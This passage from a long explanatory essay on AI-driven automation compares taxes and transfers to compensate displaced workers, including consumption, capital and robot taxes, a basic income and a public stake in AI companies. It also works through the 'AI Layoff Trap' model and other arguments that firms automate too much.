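As AI improves, the tax needed to protect substitutable workers from losses rises to 25% and then falls, because their loss levels off while the incomes being taxed keep growing. A government that promises only that no group will lose therefore faces its hardest years early, when output has grown by about a quarter. If it instead promises to share the gains equally, the tax it needs keeps rising as AI improves.

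In this model, retraining some substitutable workers as engineers lets more people earn the higher wage but does not change the gap between the two wages during the transition. That gap depends only on the productivity of AI.

Jackson and Kanik also consider a single company that controls the supply of AI. It sells less AI at a higher price than competing firms would, so the wages of substitutable workers fall less, the wages of complementary workers rise less and output is lower. The state can tax the monopolist's profit, but there is very little of it at first because both the margin on each sale and the number of sales start near zero. Substitutable workers' wages, however, begin to fall as soon as firms adopt AI. With the numbers above, the profit covers these workers' loss only once the productivity of AI reaches about 5.9. Before then, the state must also tax complementary workers.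 Proposals to support displaced workers entirely from AI profits could therefore run short when workers first need the money.

In Jackson and Kanik's model, if the state caps the price of AI at its competitive level or takes all the profit, output returns to what it would be under competition, and all workers can have more after taxes and transfers than under the monopoly. But Jackson and Kanik take the progress of AI as given, and a company that kept no profit would have no obvious way to pay for training its next AI system.

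They also assume that people work the same hours whatever the tax. But a 25% tax on engineers would come on top of the taxes they already pay, and some would work less or move abroad. Jackson and Kanik suggest reading "complementary workers" broadly, to include owners of the chips, energy and land that AI needs. This spreads the burden, but it also means taxing capital, which has its own problems.

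### Comparing the taxes

Rich countries raise much of their revenue from wages. Korinek and Lockwood show that a wage tax can raise at most s/(1 + εs) of output, where *s* is the labour share and *ε* measures how strongly working hours respond to take-home pay. American governments collect about a quarter of GDP in taxes. If *ε* is 0.5, a wage tax could not raise that much once the labour share fell below about 29%, even at the revenue-maximising rate of 88%.

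That would be a very large fall from today's level, which gives some support to ITIF's *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor’s Share of Income* (2026). The think tank argues that only a dramatic and lasting fall in the labour share would erode the tax base, and that such a fall is unlikely because displaced workers seldom leave the labour market for good. But workers can all have jobs and still receive a much smaller share of income, so finding new work is not enough to protect the tax base.

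Korinek and Lockwood would rely mainly on a consumption tax as wages shrink. A constant 25% tax on spending has the same effect as a 20% tax on wages plus a one-time 20% levy on existing wealth. Someone with $100,000 can buy $80,000 worth of goods either way. The consumption tax does not penalise saving, because people pay the same rate whether they spend now or in twenty years.

A flat consumption tax redistributes a good deal when the revenue is returned in equal payments. Suppose people spend an average of $60,000 each before a 25% tax. The tax raises $15,000 per person, which the government returns to everyone equally. A person who spends $20,000 pays $5,000 and comes out $10,000 ahead, while a person who spends $400,000 pays $100,000 and loses $85,000. However, replacing all American taxes would require a rate of about 37.5% just to fund the government, before anyone received a payment.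 At high rates, people also evade more tax and do more for themselves at home. A sudden increase would hit pensioners who had already paid tax on their wages and saved the rest.

The same principle applies to the popular proposals for taxing AI. Korinek and Lockwood favour using the ordinary sales tax to tax tokens (the units of text that a language model produces) or robot services when a household buys them. They would avoid taxing the computers and robots that firms use, at least while people still consume most of what the economy makes.

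Taxes on land and natural resources avoid most of these problems, because the owners can neither move the land nor produce less of it. But the tax base is small. Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, estimate that about 5% of world income goes to natural resources, with few signs of growth. In a country with an income of $100,000 per person, taxing all of that share would fund a payment of $5,000 to each person. They expect land to become the main source of income only once solar panels and robot factories fill the earth, which could take a long time. So even if Korinek and Stiglitz are right about where the gains eventually go, their tax could raise too little for decades.

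Monopoly profits are like land in that taxing the part beyond what was needed to attract the investment changes nobody's behaviour. That part is hard to identify. If nine AI companies fail and the tenth makes a fortune, some of that fortune is the reward that persuaded people to invest in all ten.

Trammell and Patel also favour inheritance taxes. About half of what people leave behind is money they would have spent had they lived longer, so taxing inheritances should do less to discourage saving than taxing the living would. They would tax large inheritances and add to small ones, perhaps through a payment to every newborn child.

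| Instrument | What it taxes | Effect on incentives | Who ends up paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital income tax | Profits, dividends and interest | Discourages saving and investment | Owners at first, then also workers if there is less capital |
| Consumption tax with equal payments | Household spending | Discourages paid work, leaves saving alone | People who spend more than average, including from old savings |
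| Land and resource tax | Income from things nobody can produce | Very little | Whoever owns them when the tax arrives |
| Inheritance tax | Wealth left at death | Discourages saving somewhat | Heirs to large estates |
| Public wealth fund that takes shares | Company shares | Little if owners did not expect it | Existing shareholders |
| Public wealth fund that buys shares | Whatever pays for the purchase | Depends on that tax | The taxpayers who finance it |

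### Who bears a tax on capital

Trammell and Patel think even these measures are too mild. Under full automation, they argue, the rich save more and earn higher returns, and nothing pulls their fortunes back towards the average. A steep worldwide tax on capital would be essentially the only way to stop inequality from becoming extreme. They concede that a progressive tax on consumption would have roughly the same effect, but they worry that the rich would delay spending until a government lowered the rates, and that ownership would stay concentrated.

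The economist Brian Albrecht replied to them in the Economic Forces essay on capital taxes and wages. His central point is that their two claims conflict. In their account, capital takes over the economy because robots can build more robots and factories can go anywhere. But capital that multiplies and moves so easily is also hard to tax. If governments agreed to stop capital from moving abroad to avoid the tax, savers could still spend their money instead of investing it, and the smaller capital stock would lower wages. Albrecht adds that fast progress makes AI equipment obsolete sooner, which might stop capital from accumulating before the labour share reaches zero, though he does not predict whether it will. But even if the labour share is heading for zero, he argues, workers would bear the tax in the decades before it gets there.

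The usual reply is that a tax on capital does less harm to workers' wages as labour's part in production shrinks. Korinek and Lockwood describe a late stage in which more capital no longer raises most people's earnings. At that point, taxing capital can't hurt workers by lowering their wages.

But a small labour share is not enough to reach that point. In the earlier worked example, savers insisted on a fixed return and machines did 60% of tasks. A 20% tax on capital income left workers with 2.63 instead of 2.83, a loss of 7%, even when they received all the revenue. If machines do 80% of tasks, workers get 11.8 instead of 16, a loss of 26%. The tax does more harm even though the labour share has fallen to 20%, because each worker's pay now depends on a much larger stock of machines. The reply works only when machines replace people in everything and no longer make their remaining work more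 valuable. The loss is smaller at every stage if savers would accept a somewhat lower return.

For the late stage, Korinek and Lockwood imagine that AI systems, or a few owners who already have all they want, hold the capital and reinvest nearly everything. A consumption tax then raises almost nothing, because there is little consumption to tax. They compare taxing the capital to harvesting a tree that is still growing, where taking too much now leaves less for later. In their simplest version, the best annual tax on AI capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4%. With faster growth and a different assumption about how willing people are to wait, it is about 11%. But the tax also reduces saving, and Trammell and Patel note that less saving permanently slows growth when machines drive growth by themselves.

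Sources also disagree about how heavily capital is taxed now. Korinek and Lockwood describe effective tax rates on capital as relatively low, and note that deductions for interest and depreciation can turn the tax on a debt-financed investment into a subsidy. Cato Institute's *The AI Tax Movement Is Built on a Myth* puts the top federal rate at about 40% for both labour and capital, and attributes most of the apparent difference to accounting timing. Part of the disagreement is over what to measure, since a company can pay a high rate on past profits while facing a negative rate on a new investment.

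### Paying the money out

A basic income is a regular payment that everyone receives, whether or not they work. Recipients don't have to prove that a machine took their job, which would be hard for someone a company never hired. A basic income also leaves firms' incentives to automate unchanged, which supporters of this view consider an advantage.

The difficulty with a basic income is its cost. Paying $1,000 a month to each of about 340 million Americans would cost $4.1 trillion a year, roughly half of what federal, state and local governments now collect in taxes. If output per person doubled, the same payment would be half as large a share of income. A generous basic income is therefore much easier to afford after automation has raised output than during the first layoffs.

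Some economists would rather subsidise jobs. Korinek and Stiglitz think this is better if work gives people meaning that money can't replace, though they add that most retired people seem to find meaning elsewhere. Korinek and Lockwood would tie payments to work only where work has benefits that people overlook when making their own decisions, such as social contact or political stability. Otherwise people are better off receiving the money and choosing whether to work.

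### A public stake in AI companies

A public wealth fund gives people a share of the profits as owners. Korinek and Lockwood value it mainly as insurance. If AI disappoints, the fund earns little, but then most people still have their wages. If AI replaces a great deal of labour, the shares should rise just as revenue from wage taxes falls. (Brookings, which published Korinek and Lockwood, discloses that Korinek holds an unpaid seat on an advisory council of the AI company Anthropic, and that the company had no input.)

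Senator Bernie Sanders proposed the most ambitious version in June 2026. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, he argues that AI draws on "the collective knowledge of humanity" and that the wealth it generates should benefit humanity. His bill would impose a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, paid in shares to a sovereign wealth fund. According to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), the tax would apply to AI companies with annual sales above $200 million, and companies with other lines of business would have to separate them from AI. The fund could not sell its shares, but each year it could pay out 5% of their average market value for dividends to the public and for housing, health care and education.

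Sanders estimates the fund at $7 trillion. An annual payout of 5 per cent would be $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of 340 million people, which matches his figure of around $1,000. This assumes the whole payout goes to dividends, with nothing left for housing or schools. To pay everyone $1,000 a month, the fund would need about $82 trillion, nearly twelve times as much.

The fund's payments also depend on what the companies distribute, because the fund can't sell shares. Sanders acknowledged to reporters that many AI companies do not make a profit. If the companies paid out 1% of their value a year, each person would receive about $206.

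Two leading AI companies have supported milder forms of the idea, though neither offers to hand over half of its shares. OpenAI's *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, as quoted by Roll Call, proposes a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in growth from AI. In another passage, quoted by Jackson and Kanik, it suggests higher taxes on top capital gains and corporate income. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in June that if AI permanently lowers the demand for labour, a significant part of the workforce will probably need long-term income support. He mentions a basic income financed by taxes on relevant companies or on capital gains, and investment accounts for everyone. President Trump has also talked of giving "pieces" of the companies to the public.

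### Objections to public ownership

Valuing AI companies is a common worry, since many are private and their value changes quickly. A tax paid in shares avoids part of the problem, because half the shares is half the company at any price. But someone still has to value the holdings to calculate the 5% payout. The separation rule is even harder to apply, because a company that builds AI into its search engine or office software has no obvious way to divide itself.

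Critics interviewed by The Center Square expect the tax to put American companies at a disadvantage and push them abroad, though the bill has rules against moving offshore to avoid it. A less obvious problem is that any new AI company that reaches the sales threshold would also have to pay, according to Newsday (2026). The tax could therefore discourage future investment, which a surprise levy on existing shares alone would not do. A founder whose company sells $190 million worth of AI a year would lose half the shares if sales grew a little more. For her, the one-time tax is a permanent tax on success, and it applies at a level far below the $10 billion fortune in Korinek and Stiglitz's example.

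The fund could instead buy shares at the market price, which would not scare off investors. But the price already includes the profits investors expect, so the public would gain mainly the insurance, plus any AI profits beyond those expectations. Taxpayers would also have to provide the money up front.

Ownership also gives the state two roles that can conflict, restraining AI companies and profiting from them. The bill would create a seven-member commission, which the president would nominate from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress. Senator Bernie Sanders's office says in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the commission would use its votes to block decisions that hurt Americans. Sanders told reporters that these might include decisions leading to widespread job loss. Yet a government that pays dividends out of AI profits also has a reason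 to tolerate high prices, weak competition and lax safety rules. One answer is to give the fund nonvoting shares and leave regulation to a separate agency. Sanders would reject that, because he wants the public to be able to block company decisions. Nonvoting shares would suit supporters of free automation better than his design, which would let public owners stop firms from automating.

A fund that holds only AI companies also depends on one industry. Senator Bernie Sanders's office answers that if the shares lose value, the companies, not the government, would bear the losses. That is true in the sense that the government would have paid nothing for the shares, but families who relied on the dividend would still lose income. The fund would also do badly if competition worked as its defenders hope and forced prices down until little profit remained. People would then gain as customers, so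 a poor dividend would matter less to anyone who still had a wage. A fund that owned shares in every large company would be safer, because the savings from cheap AI would probably raise some companies' profits even if the AI companies kept none of the savings.

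## The case that competing firms automate too much

Defenders of competition and supporters of transfers would both let a firm replace a worker whenever this raises its profit. Critics of excessive automation object that the firm ignores costs that fall on other people. Most focus on costs to workers. Brett Hemenway Falk, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, and Gerry Tsoukalas of Boston University go further, arguing in *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) that competing firms can automate so much that they reduce their own profits. They attribute this to a demand externality, in which one firm's layoffs reduce other firms' sales because dismissed workers spend less.

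### What a layoff costs the other firms

Suppose N firms sell in the same market, and each has the same number of tasks. A task costs w in wages if a person does it and c if AI does it, so automating it saves the firm s = w − c. If w is 1 and c is 0.3, the firm saves 0.7 per task.

The dismissed worker was also a customer. Suppose she spent half her income on this sector's products, and a new job or benefits replace 30% of her lost pay. Her income falls by 0.7, and the sector loses half of that, 0.35, in sales. In general, the sector's loss per automated task is

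l = (share of income spent in the sector) × (1 − share of income replaced) × w

The firms divide the sector's sales equally. If there are seven firms, the one that dismissed a worker loses only 0.05 in sales, while its six rivals together lose the other 0.30.

A firm that gains 0.7 and loses 0.05 would automate everything if every task were equally easy to hand over. Falk and Tsoukalas assume that integration gets harder as it proceeds, so that automating one more task costs an extra k times the share already automated. The firm stops when this extra cost has used up its gain:

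- A competing firm counts only its own lost sales and automates a share (s − l/N)/k of its tasks.
- Firms that maximised their joint profit would count all the lost sales and automate (s − l)/k.

With k = 1, competing firms automate 65% of tasks, although their joint profit is highest at 35%. The table shows the effects per original job.

| | No automation | 35% automated | 65% automated |
|---|---|---|---|
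| Change in profit | 0 | +0.061 | +0.016 |
| Workers' income, including what replaces lost pay | 1 | 0.755 | 0.545 |

Competition costs the firms about three quarters of the profit that AI could have brought them, and it costs workers another fifth of their original income. Both groups would gain if automation fell from 65% to 35%.

Workers would still be a quarter poorer than before AI arrived, though, because the 35% is the level of automation that is best for owners. A planner who valued a dollar the same whoever received it would allow no automation in this example, since each automated task costs workers 0.7 and adds at most 0.35 to joint profit.

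### Two firms in a prisoner's dilemma

The conflict is starkest with only two firms and no integration costs. In this example, workers spend 90% of their income in the sector, and nothing replaces their lost pay. Each automated task still saves 0.7, but it now reduces the sector's sales by 0.9, and each firm bears 0.45 of that loss. The table shows the change in a firm's profit per worker.

| | Rival keeps its workers | Rival automates |
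|---|---|---|
| Firm keeps its workers | 0 | −0.45 |
| Firm automates | +0.25 | −0.20 |

Each firm is 0.25 better off if it automates, whatever its rival does, so automating is the dominant strategy. Both firms therefore automate and each loses 0.20, whereas each would have stayed at zero if neither had automated.

This version needs rather extreme numbers. If workers spent only half their income in the sector, each automated task would cost the sector 0.5 in sales and save it 0.7, and both firms would profit from automating everything. The dilemma arises only when lost sales exceed the saving, so workers must spend nearly all their pay at the firms that dismiss them. Few industries meet that condition. An entire economy comes closer, but it also includes the people who receive the profits.

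### Why a pact would not hold

Suppose the seven firms in the first example promise one another to stop automating at 35%. Each would gain 0.061 per job. A firm that secretly went to 65% while the others kept their word would gain 0.106, so all seven have a reason to cheat.

Falk and Tsoukalas doubt that repeated dealings would sustain cooperation here, though they sometimes can. Automation happens inside a firm, where rivals can't easily observe it. It is also expensive to reverse, so rivals who retaliate by automating cannot undo what the cheat has done. And when there are many firms, each does so little damage to any one rival that no firm has much reason to start negotiating.

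A partial pact does less good than a full one, and the firms that stay out gain more than its members. If four of the seven firms cooperate, they automate 50% of their tasks and the other three still automate 65%. The members gain 0.028 per job and the outsiders 0.046. Competition law would also be an obstacle to any such pact.

Bargaining between a firm and its own workers does not correct the externality either. When one firm dismisses people, the lost sales hurt the owners of other firms, who take no part in the bargaining. Falk and Tsoukalas consider and reject the idea, close to Krier's, that every worker might have an AI agent to bargain for her. They think the obstacle is the incentive to cheat, which would remain even if negotiation cost nothing.

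That conclusion is too strong. A contract with penalties would remove the incentive to cheat if someone could check how much each firm had automated. Falk and Tsoukalas say that firms can't check this, yet they expect a tax office to do so, because it can demand payroll and purchasing records. An auditor with the same records could enforce a private contract. The better argument against the pact is that every firm would have to sign, and each would prefer to stay out while the others signed.

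### What would change a firm's decision

Falk and Tsoukalas then compare policies by whether each one changes what a firm gains from automating one more task. The figures below apply their formulas to the seven firms.

| Policy | Share that firms automate | Share that maximises joint profit | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 35% | 30 |
| Basic income | 65% | 35% | 30 |
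| Tax on profits | 65% | 35% | 30 |
| Workers receive half of all profits | 64% | 35% | 29 |
| Four of the seven firms restrain themselves | 56% | 35% | 21 |
| Retraining doubles the share of income replaced, to 60% | 67% | 50% | 17 |
| Automation tax of 0.30 per task | 35% | 35% | 0 |

A basic income raises everyone's spending by the same amount whether or not they have a job. Firms sell more, but dismissing one more person still reduces their sales by the same amount as before, so their incentive to automate doesn't change. A tax on profits doesn't change it either. If the government takes 20% of profit, the level of automation that gives the most profit before tax also gives the most after tax.

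Giving workers a share of the profits helps a little, because they spend some of the money in the sector. But firms would not do this voluntarily. A firm that gives its workers a dollar gets back about 7 cents in sales, since the workers spend 50 cents in the sector and six sevenths of that goes to rivals.

Retraining workers reduces the sector's loss from automation. This raises the amount of automation that is worthwhile for the sector, bringing it closer to the amount firms choose. The size of the effect depends on how well the retraining works.

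Falk and Tsoukalas also count severance pay as only a partial remedy, because firms that had to pay it would be jointly better off with even less automation. However, their formula implies that a payment of about 0.32 per automated task, fixed by law, would by itself bring automation down to 35%. Severance may therefore be as useful as a tax to anyone who wants to reach 35% rather than maximise what owners have left after paying it, and the money goes directly to the worker who lost her job.

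The automation tax charges each firm, per automated task, for the sales its rivals lose. The right rate is l × (1 − 1/N), or 0.30 here. Economists call such a charge a Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Pigou, who proposed charging people for the harm they do to others.

Who gains from the tax depends on where the revenue goes. The tax raises 0.105 per original job. If the government returns all of it equally to the firms, they earn the full 0.061, and workers' income is 0.755. If the government divides it equally among workers instead, their income rises to 0.86, but the firms' gain drops to about 0.009, less than the 0.016 they would have had without the tax. Returning about a seventh of the revenue to firms would be enough to compensate them. Owners should therefore accept the tax if they get enough of the revenue back, but a legislature that promises all of it to displaced workers should expect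 owners to oppose it.

Falk and Tsoukalas's finding that a basic income has no effect on automation has drawn the most protest. Scott Santens argues in *Economists Just Proved UBI Can't Stop AI Layoffs* that the result is built into their model, which defines a basic income as a constant that cannot affect what displaced people do next. Santens, who campaigns for a basic income, thinks a secure income would let people retrain, start businesses and hold out for better jobs. All of this would raise the share of lost income that they recover, and a higher share shrinks the externality in the model.

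He is right about the assumption, and Falk and Tsoukalas themselves warn against reading their result as a verdict on every kind of basic income. But people might also use the money to stay out of work longer, and then they would recover less of their pay. Santens cites research on Alaska, which has paid all its residents a dividend since 1982. The research found no effect on overall employment and a small increase in part-time work. This eases the concern that people would give up work, but it does not show that those who lose a job get a better one.

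Santens also rejects the tax's aim of holding firms back. He wants automation to go as fast as it safely can, with a tax only to finance the dividend. Workers might support a tax for that purpose. Atolia, Holland and Kreamer, in *Optimal taxes and basic income during an episode of automation*, find that if workers could decide by majority vote, their optimal policy would be to tax capital more heavily than labour in the long run and use the revenue for a partial basic income.

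### Lower prices, owners' spending and better jobs

The weakest part of the model is its treatment of prices. In the basic version, AI produces as much per task as a person, so the sector makes the same quantity of goods no matter how much it automates. When laid-off workers spend less, the price falls until everything sells.

Suppose each of the seven firms has one unit of work, and customers who are not the sector's workers spend 10 on its goods. At 65% automation, total sales fall from 13.5 to 11.9. Customers together pay 1.6 less for the same quantity of goods, so the price is 12% lower and the outside customers get about 13% more for their money. Falk and Tsoukalas count the loss to firms and workers but not the gain to these customers, so their claim that everyone loses is true only of firms and workers.

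The same omission affects their result that better AI makes the trap worse. Suppose an automated task yields 20% more than a human one. Each firm then has another reason to automate, because the extra output lets it take sales from its rivals. But they all do this, so none gains market share. With the numbers above, firms automate 89% of tasks instead of 65%, while joint profit is still highest at 35%. The sector also makes 18% more goods and sells them at 29% lower prices. Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that measuring welfare in money understates this benefit, and they don't claim that better AI makes people worse off overall.

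The basic model also assumes that owners spend none of their profits in the sector. If they spend half, competing firms automate 61% of tasks instead of 65%. The gap closes only as owners' spending approaches all their profits. The model also treats the 0.3 that firms pay for AI as lost to the sector, although AI companies have employees and shareholders who buy things. Across the whole economy, demand depends on whether the people who receive the money spend as much of it as the dismissed workers did, and on whether central banks and governments can make up any shortfall.

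A more fundamental objection is that competing firms automate too little if displaced workers move to better-paid jobs. If automation replaces 120% of the lost income, each automated task adds 0.1 to the sector's sales, and most of that goes to rivals. Competing firms would then automate 71% of tasks, when 80% would be best for them jointly. The externality is positive in this case, so the right policy is a subsidy.

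Falk and Tsoukalas consider this unlikely, because studies of past layoffs found that laid-off workers lost a great deal of income for a long time. But those studies follow individuals, and the model depends on total income from work. Total wages can still rise if a dismissed clerk never regains her old income but automation creates well-paid jobs for electricians in data centres. If one accepts their assumptions, Caselli and Manning's result that better machines raise the average wage in the long run implies an eventual subsidy. The case for the tax is therefore strongest in the years before new machines and new jobs have raised wages.

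Falling wages do not stop firms from automating too much. If the wage drops from 1 to 0.8, replacing a person saves only 0.5, and firms automate 46% of tasks, although their joint profit would be highest at 22%. The workers who keep their jobs also earn less. Letting new firms enter the market does not help either, because with more firms, each bears less of the damage. A basic income could slightly worsen the problem by raising profits and so attracting more entrants.

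In the model, a single firm that owned the whole sector would bear all of the lost sales, so it would automate exactly 35%. Merging the seven firms would therefore work as well as the tax. This result depends on the assumption that output is fixed, which prevents a monopolist from producing less and charging more. It does not show that competition authorities should approve mergers.

The number of firms also matters less than the paper's emphasis on fragmented industries suggests, because most of the excess automation appears with only a few competitors. Two firms would automate 52.5% of tasks, seven would automate 65%, and a thousand just under 70%.

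Falk and Tsoukalas chose these numbers to illustrate the mechanism, and none of them is an estimate. They say that layoffs are not yet large enough for the mechanism to be visible. One sign of it would be falling profits across an industry that is also laying off many workers. In ordinary models a cheaper technology raises profits, so this pattern would be hard to explain without the externality. They suggest looking at customer support, software services and the back offices of banks. Klarna's figures would not be evidence for or against the theory, because it concerns how layoffs affect other companies' sales.

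A later version of the paper apparently limits the role of the tax further. According to Suan Dusit University's *Paper Review* (2026), which summarises the June 3 version, AI eventually becomes so productive that even a planner who cares about workers would choose full automation. Competing firms would make the same choice, so the tax has nothing left to correct. Wages do not recover, so the remaining task is to pay households a basic income out of profits.

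The original formula already suggests this. If the integration cost k falls from 1 to 0.65, competing firms automate everything, while joint profit is highest at 54% automation. If k falls to 0.35, joint profit is also highest at full automation. The tax is thus most useful when integration is cheap enough that competing firms automate heavily but still expensive enough that doing so lowers their joint profit.

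### Workers who cannot borrow

Other economists also conclude that firms automate too much, but their arguments do not rely on lost sales. *Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2024) starts from two difficulties for displaced workers, who need time to find a new occupation and can rarely borrow from banks against wages they might earn later.

Suppose a machine replaces a worker who earns $50,000 a year. She earns $30,000 for four years while she retrains and looks for work, then returns to $50,000 or more. If she could borrow against her later income, she could spread the loss over her whole career and barely change how she lives. Without a loan, she has to cut her spending by up to 40% straight away, and she would give up a lot of later income to have a little more now.

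A firm deciding whether to automate compares costs and savings across years at the market interest rate, which reflects the patience of people who can save and borrow. At that rate, a few hard years followed by higher output may look very worthwhile. The firm ignores that those early years matter far more to displaced workers. When many firms automate at once, they concentrate the losses in the years when these workers have the least to fall back on.

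Beraja and Zorzi find that a government should slow automation down even if it does not want to redistribute income. In the working-paper version, the best policy raises welfare by 4%. Zorzi has said that the government could stop taxing automation after about 40 years, once displaced workers have found new jobs or retired and new workers have trained for less exposed occupations.

This argument is more secure than the one about lost sales because it does not depend on a particular number of firms or a shortage of demand, and the two difficulties it starts from are common among people who lose their jobs. Supporters of transfers could reply that the obvious remedy is to give or lend these workers money. Beraja and Zorzi agree that the tax is a second-best policy, for governments that cannot fully solve the borrowing problem. But they find that slowing automation brings important gains even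 when the government already provides generous social insurance.

### Machines that cost more than the labour they free

In the earlier example, a robot costing $6 an hour replaced a worker who earned $10 and could earn only $5 elsewhere, so no transfer could leave both sides better off. Acemoglu and Restrepo think such cases are common.

The difference between the worker's $10 wage and the $5 she could earn elsewhere is a wage premium. Premiums arise when an employer pays more to keep staff from leaving or shirking, or when a union has won higher wages. The firm counts the premium as a cost, but for the economy as a whole it is only a payment from one person to another. While she does this job, the economy gives up only the $5 worth of output she would produce in her next best one. A robot that uses $6 worth of resources to replace her therefore wastes $1, even though it raises the firm's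 profit by $4.

In *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, Acemoglu and Restrepo add that firms seek out jobs that pay a wage premium, because the higher the premium, the more a firm saves by replacing the worker. Automation therefore goes first to the jobs where the saving is least likely to be a real gain. The two economists estimate that the loss of premiums offset 60 to 90% of what automation added to American productivity between 1980 and 2016.

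Some premiums arguably deserve to disappear. If a closed profession charges twice what its services are worth, its customers would welcome a machine that brought the price down. But removing the barriers to entry would also lower the price, without spending resources on a machine. The argument for restraint is stronger where the premium is useful, for instance because well-paid staff work more carefully.

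Acemoglu and Restrepo also worry about machines that are barely cheaper than the workers they replace. If a worker costs $20 an hour and a machine costs $19.80, the firm saves 20 cents an hour by switching, and the worker loses her job. Taxes can even lead firms to choose machines that cost more, before tax, than the labour they replace. Suppose a firm pays $3 in payroll tax on top of a worker's $20 wage, but almost no tax on a machine that costs $21. The firm saves about $2 by switching, although the machine costs $1 more than the worker before tax.

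If the government cannot cut the tax on labour far enough, it may do better to tax capital less and discourage automation in these marginal tasks, rather than raise the tax on capital to match the tax on labour. A general capital tax also makes machines more expensive in tasks where they are far better than people and firms should use plenty of them. An automation tax can in principle discourage the $19.80 machine without affecting how many machines a firm uses in tasks it automated long ago.

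### How large a robot tax should be

Two groups of economists have calculated a tax on robots that would redistribute income when the income tax alone can't do so fully. Beraja and Zorzi, comparing this work with their own, point out that firms in these models do not automate more than is efficient.

Diamond and Mirrlees's case for leaving machines untaxed assumes that the government can tax different kinds of workers at different rates. *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro, 2017) assumes instead that the government can see what people earn but not what kind of work they could do.

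Suppose a routine worker earns $20 an hour and makes $40,000 in 2,000 hours, while an engineer who earns $50 an hour could make the same amount in 800. If the government gives generous benefits to people who earn $40,000, the engineer may decide to work two days a week and collect them too. This limits how much the government can give. A robot tax narrows the gap in pay before any income tax. If routine pay rises to $21 an hour and the engineer's falls to $48, she needs 875 hours to match a routine worker's $42,000. Working part time becomes less tempting, so the government can give more to routine workers.

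The tax also makes production less efficient, so the best rate is low. In a 2020 version of the paper, Rebelo and colleagues put it at 5.1% in the decade from 2018, 2.2% in the decade from 2028, 0.6% in the decade from 2038, and zero after that. The tax is meant to help people who chose a routine occupation long ago and can't change it. Younger people can still choose, and too much support for routine workers would discourage them from learning other skills.

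Rebelo and colleagues note that, under that plan, every future government would be tempted to tax robots again to help the routine workers of its own day, and that if young people expect this, fewer of them will train for non-routine work. The model also defines robots as anything that replaces routine workers and makes non-routine workers more productive, but AI that writes software replaces non-routine workers. If young people can no longer tell which occupations are safe, the reason for letting the tax fall to zero is weaker.

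Costinot and Werning (2022), in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, make fewer assumptions about how production works. They show that the size of the robot tax depends mainly on how much an additional robot changes wages at different points of the income distribution. They measure this with Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimates for industrial robots in the United States from 1990 to 2007. Each robot widened pay differences very little by these estimates, but total pay was 245 times spending on robots, so a small effect on wages is large relative to the price of a robot. Costinot and Werning arrive at a tax of about 4.3%, with a range of 3.8 to 6.4%.

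Other versions of the calculation give lower figures. *Should we tax robots?* (Dizikes, 2022), an article for MIT's news office, reports a range of 1 to 3.7%. In it, Werning describes people who want a steep tax as "qualitatively right, but quantitatively off". Both groups find a rate of a few per cent, and that order of magnitude matters more than the precise rate.

More automation does not necessarily justify a higher tax. In an example from Costinot and Werning, the best robot tax falls as robots become cheaper, even though inequality rises. Each additional robot affects relative wages less than the one before, so discouraging it achieves less. The income tax should rise instead. In the 2019 draft of the same paper, they also prove that technological progress is still desirable even when the government has only these imperfect taxes.

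The tax in Falk and Tsoukalas's example is far larger. It adds 0.30 to a task that AI does for 0.30, which doubles the price of automation. The taxes differ partly because they have different purposes, but much of the gap comes from the numbers used to calculate them. The robot taxes are based on the measured effects of robots when they were still rare, with slightly more than one for every thousand American workers in 2007. The 0.30 is based on invented values for spending and lost income. Legislators can't use either result to set a tax on AI in 2026, though only the robot tax calculations show how to derive one from data.

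### What counts as an automated task

An automation tax needs a definition of what it taxes. Costinot and Werning quote a usable definition of factory robots from earlier work, which describes a machine that is "automatically controlled, reprogrammable, and multipurpose". But most AI is software, and it often changes a job without taking over any complete task. If a law firm goes from three junior lawyers to one with an AI assistant, somebody has to decide whether the firm has automated two jobs or bought the remaining lawyer a better tool.

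A tax based on layoffs would be easier to administer, but it would miss a great deal of automation that happens without them. Klarna, for example, has shrunk mainly by not replacing people who leave. A new company that uses AI from the start would have no one to lay off and would pay nothing, while an older rival that cut its staff to the same size would pay in full. The tax would therefore favour companies simply for being newer.

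Falk and Tsoukalas argue that a rough tax is still worth having. In their model, the lost profit grows with the square of the gap between actual and best automation. A tax of 0.15, half the correct rate, brings automation down to 50% and recovers three quarters of the loss. They would let the tax office estimate automation from payroll records and purchases of AI services. Rough estimates work if they only make the tax too low. They may work less well if the office mistakes useful software for a replacement for workers, because the tax then falls on tools that help people do their jobs.

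Marginal Revolution's *Should we tax robots?* (2017) asks why a government that wants to slow the replacement of workers should tax robots when it could subsidise wages. A firm that has to pay more for robots might switch to other inputs, such as natural resources, instead of hiring people. In Falk and Tsoukalas's model, paying firms 0.30 for each task that a person does would reduce automation to 35%, just as the tax would. The subsidy would be much easier to administer, because the government would need to count only employees, which it already does. But it would cost 0.195 per original job, whereas the tax would raise 0.105, so other taxpayers would have to fund it. A cut in payroll taxes is the mildest form of this policy, and it would also remove some of the bias towards machines that worries Acemoglu and Restrepo.

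Governments have so far done little. Dizikes reports that South Korea reduced its incentives for companies to install robots, which is not quite a tax, and that European Union policymakers considered a robot tax but did not adopt one. A country that acted alone would risk driving the automated work abroad, where a company can run the same software and sell the results back. Falk and Tsoukalas suggest that countries coordinate their taxes or charge imports for the automation used to produce them, as some climate policies charge imports for carbon. To set such a charge, customs officials would have to work out, without access to a foreign firm's payroll, which tasks it had automated.

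## The case for bargaining by organised workers

Advocates of organised labour want employees to negotiate as a group with their firm over how it introduces machines and who gets the savings. Employees usually already know which tasks the firm has automated, whereas a government would have to find this out in order to tax automation. Advocates also doubt promises of later compensation, because workers whom nobody needs may be unable to make a legislature keep its promises.

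### Why one worker may earn less than she adds

A worker can expect to earn her marginal product only if other employers would bid for her. A cleaner in a town with one large employer has no other employer to turn to, so that employer can pay her less than her marginal product. Economists call this power monopsony.

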